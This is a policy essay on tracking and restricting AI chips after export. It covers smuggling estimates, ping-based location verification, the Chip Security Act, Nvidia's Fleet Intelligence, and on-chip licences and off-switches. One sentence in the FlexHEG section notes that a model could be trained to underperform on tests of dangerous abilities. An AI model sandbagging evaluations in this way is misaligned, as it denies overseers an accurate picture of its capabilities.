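Customers can't refuse a feature they have never heard of. The faulty laptop chips caused no protest until a customer noticed them, and colour printers had carried tracking dots for well over a decade before most owners knew. A feature can also escape attention even if it isn't secret. Sun Microsystems was putting serial numbers in its processors when the boycott of Intel began, but it sold mainly to businesses and had not advertised the numbers as a way to identify people online.

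Some later measures were covert. In 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents describing a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the public argument over key escrow, which is plausible, but they have no documentary evidence for it. One suspect component became an official standard and remained one for years after outside researchers published their doubts about it in 2007. When the wider programme became public, American technology companies lost much of their customers' trust, even among customers whose products had never contained a weakness.

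The survival of a hidden measure is not evidence that people accept it, because nobody has asked them. Comparisons of success are also skewed, because only the covert measures that became known can be counted. Unlike a secret weakness, Clipper had named key-holders, a published procedure and a requirement for legal authority, and the public could reject it, which made it more legitimate in some respects. A control's commercial failure does not prove that the control was wrong either, because buyers consider what a product does for them, and the victim of a crime that a wiretap might have solved has no say in which telephone the criminal buys.

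Some openly proposed controls did survive. In 1994, the year of the Clipper standard, Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to keep their digital networks open to lawful wiretaps. Privacy groups fought it and won a concession that companies would not have to break encryption their customers had added. The law survived, and it had two advantages over Clipper: an elected legislature had voted for it, and it applied to the network, so customers could not avoid it by choosing another telephone.

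Intel returned to chip identity in 2008 with a different design. Its newer keys let a processor prove that it is a genuine Intel product without revealing which one it is, so websites cannot use them to track people. By 2016 Intel had shipped more than 2.4 billion of these keys.

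## Tracking where AI chips are after export

American officials now want to find missing AI chips, much as Schneier had hoped to use Intel's serial number to find stolen processors. The people they are after, however, have usually bought the chips. Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale, using signals, records or inspection. Nvidia already runs a version of it, and Congress may soon require some form of it.

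### How many chips reach China

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate relayed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That would be enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. Feldgoise was careful about such figures, which depend on an assumption about how much smuggling nobody has detected. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90 per cent is hidden, it is ten times as much.

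As a separate check, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. This gap would appear if exporters hid the shipments from Malaysian customs and importers declared them in China. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and Juniewicz describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling. At $30,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000 chips, or fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of each server. That would be less than a quarter of the larger estimate, so either most smuggled chips take other routes or one of the figures is wrong.

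There are other routes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, describes purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four federal cases since 2025, which together involve hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In each case, prosecutors describe shell companies and false paperwork.

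Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" when restricted B300 chips turned up in the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of Nvidia's sales, since the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are about 2 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. But they matter more to China, which has only a small share of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate.

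Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted. These trackers work only until someone unpacks the crate, and investigators have to suspect a shipment before they can plant one. A check that uses the chip's own device key has neither limitation.

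An on-chip check would cover only the chips that carry it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. A check built into Nvidia's products would not have caught those chips.

### How a delay becomes a distance

Satellite positioning suits data centres badly because the signals often cannot get through the walls and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative is ping-based location verification, which times how long a chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the idea for these chips.

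1. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test. Each one draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

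Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* is at most 100*t* kilometres.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres to the north, because an answer from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. A cautious verifier might instead use the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres and still rules out China.

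If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, an area that includes Malaysia and a large part of China. It may be in China, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. A quick answer is strong evidence that a chip is where it should be, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow answer proves very little, since many things can cause a delay.

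Landmark servers have to be near honest owners' chips to get quick answers, because real networks take indirect routes and pass through equipment that adds delay. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on verifying chip location, assumes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times slower than the ideal. At that speed, an honest chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of a landmark to pass a 6-millisecond test, although the physical limit would be 600 kilometres. The post adds that a network this dense might be prohibitively expensive, and that the servers would be hardest to trust where smuggling is common.

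Like attestation, the method fails if someone extracts a chip's device key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose recognising each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware, an approach that worked in small tests.

### The CSET assessment

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough study of these methods, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. They favour location verification on balance but say its shortcomings have had too little attention.

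One of those shortcomings is precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relying on another outlet's account of the study, gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so tiny variations in a network are enough to blur the result. A 20-mile error still lets a verifier tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour, so a chip that moved across town to a different company would appear not to have moved.

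CSET compared five ways to track AI chips after export: visits by inspectors, inspections of chips that owners send in, video inspections, inventories that companies keep with special software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping checks. CSET judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping checks and physical inspections met all four standards. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

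To choose between the two that passed, the researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks, so within the range the researchers tried, the ranking does not depend on any single guess about costs or smuggling rates. The ranking does not show whether ping checks are worth their cost. CSET calls that cost "feasible but non-trivial", while a 2024 IAPS paper puts the setup cost at less than $1 million. A working system would also need staff to keep records as chips change hands and inspectors to visit when something looks wrong.

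CSET recommends using inspections for that purpose, because a ping check cannot show why a chip failed to answer. Chips break, owners switch them off, and racks sit in warehouses waiting for electricity. If a million exported chips had to answer every week and 1 per cent were silent for innocent reasons, BIS, the agency that enforces the export controls, would have 10,000 silent chips to explain. Smugglers tend to move chips in bulk, which makes the problem easier. If all 2,000 chips from one order fall silent in the same month, investigators can start with that order.

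CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smugglers spend money on evading them, which is a more modest aim than stopping smuggling. Feldgoise said that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know exactly how much. A false alarm leads to an inspector's visit or a telephone call, whereas a 3D printer that wrongly flagged a hinge would not print it. BIS can therefore tolerate a fairly high error rate if it has enough staff to follow up.

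The study recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four standards, and watch how the methods perform. After this testing period, BIS could require the best one or leave the choice open. This approach seems wise, given that Nvidia discovered the gap in its mining limit only after the cards were on sale. But a company free to choose may well pick whatever bothers its customers least, as DVD-player makers did with region codes.

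CSET's study proposes making a single body responsible for tracking chips, because each seller in a chain of resales can honestly report that it no longer has the chip. That body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, would know where each chip is supposed to be, however many times it is sold, and would report any chip found elsewhere.

CSET prefers to have a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran them would be reporting on its own customers.

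### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to CSIS, that version would have required makers to add "chip security mechanisms" to high-performance AI chips before exporting them, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links the bill to the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025, which also favoured location verification. In August a senior official said the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips that would make them easier to track, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

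On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. As quoted by Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, the bill defines a chip security mechanism as one based on software, firmware or hardware, or as "a physical security mechanism", and the first example is a periodic audit at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, including inspections, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce chose inspections, the Act could take effect without changing any chip. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, treats the change as fundamental because trackers on the chips would replace reliance on licensing paperwork,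 but that would depend on which option Commerce chose.

Commerce would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible on the day the law is enacted. Rehman objects that a year is far too long when AI is advancing so fast, and assumes that industry pressure is why the 2025 version's shorter deadlines were extended. However, CSET advises testing before mandating, which is a reason not to shorten the deadline. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. This second objection is stronger because prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that an inspection was staged.

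The text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. BISI notes that Chinese firms operating in the United States may legally buy the same chips there. Taking such a chip abroad later would be illegal, but the chip might lack the mechanism unless the maker had fitted it to every chip it sold. This is a reason to put the mechanism in all chips, which is also simpler for manufacturing.

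### Who supports tracking, and who objects

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other companies in the industry signed a letter supporting the bill.

Nvidia's engineers may not share the association's doubts either. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that he had worked through the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives. He said they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

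Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral, but it is believable because Nvidia was by then offering customers a tool that estimates location from delays. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also noted in May that developers had demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. Its article, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), presents the bill as a practical way to close an enforcement gap. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because a demonstration with cooperative owners does not show how well a check works against people trying to deceive it. Nvidia could therefore be right that it can build the system, even if nobody knows how well it would work.

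Dorsey exaggerates the gap, though, in writing that "we have no idea where they go". Epoch AI could match most frontier AI chips to their owners, although this doesn't establish which building each chip is in.

Privacy has been a smaller issue than it was with the Pentium III. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that location checks would not reveal what models a chip trains or what data it processes. It adds that chip operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which reveals more about a customer's business than a rough location does. It quotes a clause that stops officials from using the bill to require a kill switch. These are good answers for a company that rents out thousands of chips. But foreign governments and their national companies may worry more about what a later update could add than about what the check collects today,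 and the bill cannot resolve that concern.

CSIS raises a related commercial concern, that foreign buyers will turn to other suppliers if American chips come with tracking. For now, buyers who want the fastest chips have few alternatives, and demand exceeds Nvidia's supply. Nobody has published a measurement of how many orders American chipmakers would lose by adding a location check, and the number will change as Huawei and others improve their chips.

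Another objection is that a chip's location means little by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The location reading would be the same in both cases. The article's claim that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale is less convincing, because the bill would not require continuous tracking and checking each chip once a day or once a week would be much easier.

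### The defence bill

Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes almost every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions in October, when the full House had passed its text but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate version.

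On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), summarising a Politico report, calls this a significant endorsement of measures that lawmakers want in the defence bill. Scott's support improves the Act's chances, but negotiators can still accept some chip measures and drop others. As of early December the Act is not law, and the final text of the defence bill is expected later in the month.

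### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (10 December 2025) reported that Nvidia, without waiting for Congress, had built a location feature and had been demonstrating it privately for some months. It would be an optional software update for customers, available first on the Blackwell generation of chips. The software would monitor computing performance and estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with servers run by Nvidia.

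A smuggler would not install an optional tracker. But the software, called Fleet Intelligence, is free and useful to honest owners, because a company with thousands of chips in several countries wants to know where they are and whether they are working.

Over the following year Nvidia gradually made it mandatory for more cloud companies. In early November 2026 cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia presented the step as a way to help with "the complex issue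 of possible smuggling and diversion".

Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing. That is about half of one per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement did not say, among other things, when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive the data at other times. Printer makers similarly left open who could read their tracking dots, and police forces went on to use them.

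Fleet Intelligence also has limited reach because its attestation, according to Nvidia, works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Many of the chips smuggled in 2024 belong to the generation before Blackwell, so the tool would not find them even if their current owners installed it.

The requirement probably works best on legitimate cloud firms that might be tempted to resell some chips or ask a customer few questions. These firms need Nvidia's goodwill to get their next order, and a shortage of chips gives Nvidia strong leverage over them. It has no such leverage over a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear. Nvidia says it will also keep checking after shipment that chips are at the customer's site, and these checks reach buyers who would never cooperate with software.

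Nvidia made the announcement three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, which suggests that it wanted to show senators it could police its own sales. It also said it would appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and a vice-president to lead a team assessing the security risks of its products and customers. The board had already set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November. Because the programme is voluntary, Nvidia can choose the method, the customers and the date, and can relax the rules later if they start to reduce its sales. Nvidia also runs the system itself, which CSET advised against.

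### Who is using the chip

Even a perfect location check would verify only part of what export rules cover. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish verifying where a chip is from verifying who has access to it and what they are doing with it. If location checks made smuggling harder, some Chinese buyers would presumably rent chips abroad instead, which location checks cannot detect.

A separate rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. The rule requires overseas data centres to get a US licence if they supply companies based in China with computing power totalling more than 12 million points on the scale that US export rules use for processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that were already above the limit have until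 17 February 2027 to comply. Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide and says it supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

No signal from a chip reveals who has rented it, so enforcement depends on the cloud company's records. Faisal relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much computing each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment on it. But a cloud company may not know who is behind a customer, and a front company that can deceive a distributor can presumably deceive a cloud company too.

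## AI chips that would limit or verify their own use

Researchers have designed other on-chip controls that would cover some of what a location check misses. Some would restrict a chip that lacks recent approval or limit how many chips can work together. Others would produce a signed record of what a chip has done.

### Renewable licences

CNAS compared an operating licence for an AI chip to the product licence that unlocks commercial software, except that the chip's owner would have to keep renewing the operating licence. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a version that works offline. O'Gara and colleagues explain how it could work.

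1. The chip leaves the factory with an identity number and the licensing authority's public number, both in memory that the owner cannot change.
2. The owner asks the authority for a licence. If the authority agrees, it signs a short file that names the chip, numbers the licence and allows a set amount of work.
3. The owner loads the file into the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature and its own identity number. It also checks that it has not used this licence before.
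5. A meter in the chip counts the work. When the chip reaches the limit, it slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

An H100 running at the training speed given earlier performs about 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week. If each licence covered that amount, a smuggler who stole a newly licensed chip would get a week of full use from it. In RAND's version, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance once the licence runs out, so a one-day job would take 100 days.

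A valid licence shows that the authority approved an amount of work on a particular chip, but not what program the chip ran or who rented it. The authority could still ask for a location check or a customer list before each renewal, and an owner who refused would lose the use of the chip. Keeping a console offline helps its owner avoid the maker's bans, but a chip kept offline would still stop working when its licence ran out.

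Intel On Demand, a commercial service, already requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. CNAS thought a firmware update could add an early form of licence to exported AI chips. But Intel's customers are businesses with contracts and reputations to protect, so the service is weak evidence of how well a licence would hold up against smugglers.

### Off-switches spread through the chip

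If one piece of firmware checks the licence, an attacker may have to defeat only that piece. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's calculations, such as addition or routing data, and keeps its own allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

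The name "off-switch" is slightly misleading, because the authority turns a chip off by no longer issuing licences rather than by sending it a signal. A signal might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Issuing the licences would be more demanding. The paper's own calculation assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. For a million chips, the licensing authority would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers could handle this, but the authority could not lock its signing keys in a vault and take them out only occasionally.

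In the class-break formula, spreading the check through the chip is meant to raise *c*, the cost of defeating each additional chip. The paper's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking three or four in a laboratory would not defeat the design. The design uses standard circuit components, but it has to be included in a chip before manufacture, so it can't help with chips already sold.

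### Limits on linking chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A control could therefore leave each chip at full speed and restrict its connections to others. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the manufacturer groups chips into fixed sets, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside it. In the second, each chip checks the identity of other chips and connects to only a limited number of them, which a regulator can raise or lower.

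*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, to limit communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Suppose a model has 100 billion numbers that training adjusts, each taking up two bytes. Sending a complete set of updates at 1 gigabyte a second would take 200 seconds. If the training run needs 100,000 such exchanges, they alone would take about 230 days.

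That calculation assumes that training will continue to need frequent exchanges, which is the proposal's weak point. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) using chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing large scientific computations. Pods also make maintenance harder, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would need permission to join.

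A reliable networking limit would cap the size of a cluster but would not show what the cluster was computing. The compute policy researcher Lennart Heim and colleagues cautioned that chips with built-in networking limits "do not exist today", though companies could perhaps develop them. The H100 can already encrypt data on one of its connections. If the faster links between chips were encrypted, an authority could control the size of a cluster by deciding which chips receive the keys.

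### Recording what a chip has run

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and which firmware it is running. Several proposals would extend it to the computations the chip performs. The simplest would report how much computation the chip had done. A second kind would classify the work, for example as AI training or a weather simulation. The most detailed would verify particular facts, such as whether a developer used a certain dataset or ran a required safety test.

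Software can identify AI training fairly well when nobody is trying to deceive it. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier that did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. At that rate, it would misclassify 50,000 of every million jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against users who disguise their work.

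Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, because both put much the same load on a chip. A rule may also depend on the developer's safeguards or on what the finished model can do, and neither appears in the chip's measurements. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed computing licences for AI agents, therefore leaves it to people and institutions outside the chip to decide whether an agent caused harm.

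A verifier who counts operations doesn't have to judge their purpose, but does need to know which chips worked together. Ten thousand chips running separate small jobs can report the same totals as ten thousand training one large model, so proposals for counting often include some check on the cluster. A limit on training computation may also miss other ways to improve a model, such as building on an earlier model or using more computation when the model answers questions.

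Other designs require the developer to report what the chips were used for. In a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training and record its fingerprint. The developer would give inspectors an account of the training run, and they would rerun parts of it on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results matched the fingerprints, the account would probably be true.

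Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the segments instead of all of them. If a fraction *q* of the segments is false and inspectors check *k* of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If 1 per cent are false, 100 checks give a 63 per cent chance and 300 checks give 95 per cent. But the sample is drawn only from declared work, so it would not include a training run on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

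Heim and colleagues wrote that detailed verification is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data in a protected area of the chip, may eventually allow verification without that access. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described this feature as better suited to checks on a single chip than to verifying a full training run across thousands of chips. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated the protected areas of commercial processors.

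### FlexHEG, a sealed unit with changeable rules

The most ambitious design combines all these functions and lets the rules change after the sale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls it a flexHEG. The AI chip and its memory would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data and instructions that enter or leave. If sensors detected tampering, the enclosure would erase its secret keys so that nobody could use the chip to sign false claims, and it could also destroy the chip.

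Guarantee processors could combine their records across a data centre. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. The processors could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run that had not passed a required test. The owner alone might choose the rules, or a group of governments might have to approve them. The chip would stop working unless its owner installed a firmware update perhaps every three months, and these updates would let the maker repair many flaws after the sale.

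The design is meant to be open to inspection by everyone, including rival governments, unlike the sealed component that central banks gave to Adobe. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so the proposal also calls for monitoring the supply chain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so different parties can make them. That might help two rivals trust the unit, because neither could have rigged it alone.

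FlexHEG could not guarantee that the test was reliable. A developer might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this is an unsolved problem. They are confident that some version of the hardware is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be.

The enclosure would create practical problems too. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips need a lot of cooling, that technicians need access to them for repairs and that false alarms could interrupt training. If each enclosure raised a false alarm only once in a hundred years, a data centre with 10,000 of them would still have about 100 a year. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, that would cost $3 million a year, on top of the interruptions.

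### What exists in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* graded these ideas by how close they are to use. The grades are based on public documents, so they would not reflect a secret prototype inside a chip company.

| Control | Grade, April 2026 | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Licence enforced by the chip | Needs research and development | Signature checks, commercial licences for processor functions |
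| Off-switch blocks | Needs research and development | Standard circuits, but no chip that uses them this way |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative | Encryption on one H100 connection |
| Classifying work as AI training | Usable with cooperative customers | Classifiers tested on data-centre records |
| Verifying details of a training run | Needs research and development | Confidential computing on single chips |
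| FlexHEG | Needs research and development | Open-source designs for security processors |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Methods for shared signatures |

The paper found no working prototype of an on-chip meter meant for governance. The H100 counts operations and data transfers, but its counters are for finding faults, and firmware can access them. The paper suggests adapting these counters for cooperative domestic companies and developing sealed units for international agreements.

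CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* allows another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If leading firms began in January 2027, the controls would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Because AI is advancing so quickly, a government that expects to need these controls by 2030 would have to start well before it knew exactly what to use them for.

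### Who could defeat or misuse the controls

A capable state that holds the chips openly remains the hardest opponent. Off-switch blocks would force it to work on each chip separately, but it might be willing to do that. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats resisting such a state as an ambition, which seems right because nobody has yet built the design and attacked it.

The licensing authority's private keys would be a new target. A thief could use them to approve unlimited use of every chip that accepted them, and if someone destroyed all the copies, the chips would stop working for good. The paper recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. Even a sophisticated company can fail to protect its signing credentials, as the theft of Nvidia's signing certificates in 2022 showed.

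Whoever holds the keys could also abuse them. *Resourced Authority* describes that party as the real governing authority, whatever the official rules say. Sharing the keys among several parties helps, but requiring more of them to sign each licence makes theft harder and a shutdown easier. If any *m* of *n* key holders can issue a licence, a thief needs *m* keys, and *n* − *m* + 1 holders can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. For example, if five governments hold keys and all must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but any one government can shut down everyone's chips. If only three must sign, a thief needs three keys and a shutdown takes three refusals.

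The controls could also be misused for spying. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify companies' work, how they would protect what they learned and whether the police could use it. They propose collecting very little, such as whether a training run passed a threshold, and not the training data. That is sensible, but Europol's use of printer dots for documents suggests that such a limit should be written into the law and, where possible, built into the chip, because a chip that never records the training data cannot reveal it.

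Foreign customers might buy elsewhere. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argues that buyers would fear a shutdown by Washington, and that American officials would be outraged if another country tried the same thing. CNAS replies that secure controls could persuade Washington to permit sales it would otherwise ban. A buyer with no legal access to the best American chips might accept a licence to get them, but one who can already buy them freely would only lose by it. Janet Egan and Heim have since argued in a CNAS article that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. That would make an off-switch largely unnecessary, because the owner of a data centre can close a customer's account.

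Older chips would remain outside the system. O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies are producing ever more chips without controls, so they put a high value on controls that firmware could add later. But an owner who wants to avoid the controls will not install that firmware. The problem would shrink over time as old chips break down and new ones outperform them, but on the schedule above, makers would keep selling uncontrolled chips until at least 2028.

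### The H20 dispute

The idea of an off-switch in AI chips caused a diplomatic dispute before any government had required one. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had lifted a ban on selling the chip to China about two weeks earlier. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report, says the regulator cited unnamed American experts for its claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door.

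The claim did not show that the H20 could do these things, because a company can develop a technology without putting it in a particular product. But the regulator's statement also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. In May, Representative Bill Foster (2025) had proposed both location checks and time-limited licences for AI chips in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. According to CSIS, the first version of the Chip Security Act would have had two departments study functions that throttle a chip. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so outsiders can't tell how much of the complaint came from fear and how much from industrial policy.

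Nvidia answered publicly in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which stated that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and noted that its chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. It also cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access creates a central weakness and destroys trust.

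The comparison with Clipper is fair when it comes to the keys, and Nvidia was right that customers have to trust whoever holds them. But Nvidia equated a secret back door with a published licence, and a buyer can read a licence's terms and refuse the chip. CNAS also meant its controls mainly for data-centre chips, so a hospital scanner need not have them. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the argument, since it was using the post to reassure Chinese customers and discourage American legislators.

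American legislators have since retreated on this point, as the kill-switch clause in the current Chip Security Act shows.

Nvidia's Chinese business did not recover even after Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200. In July 2026 an American commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A month later James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing was admitting limited numbers but that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By then Chinese chips dominated the market. In November Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping its US-approved chips to China, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping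 US-approved AI chips to China*). The dispute over back doors may have contributed to the poor sales, but China's drive for self-sufficiency would probably have reduced them anyway.

Nvidia has also moved somewhat from its 2025 position, which defended monitoring software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence monitors chips and is not a kill switch, but cloud companies outside the United States will no longer be able to decline it.

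## How far the older cases resemble AI chips

The table compares the older restrictions. Times run from a product's launch, or from Clipper's announcement, to its first public defeat.

| Case | What it checks | Opponent | First public defeat | Repair after sale | Who paid | Did buyers know? | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
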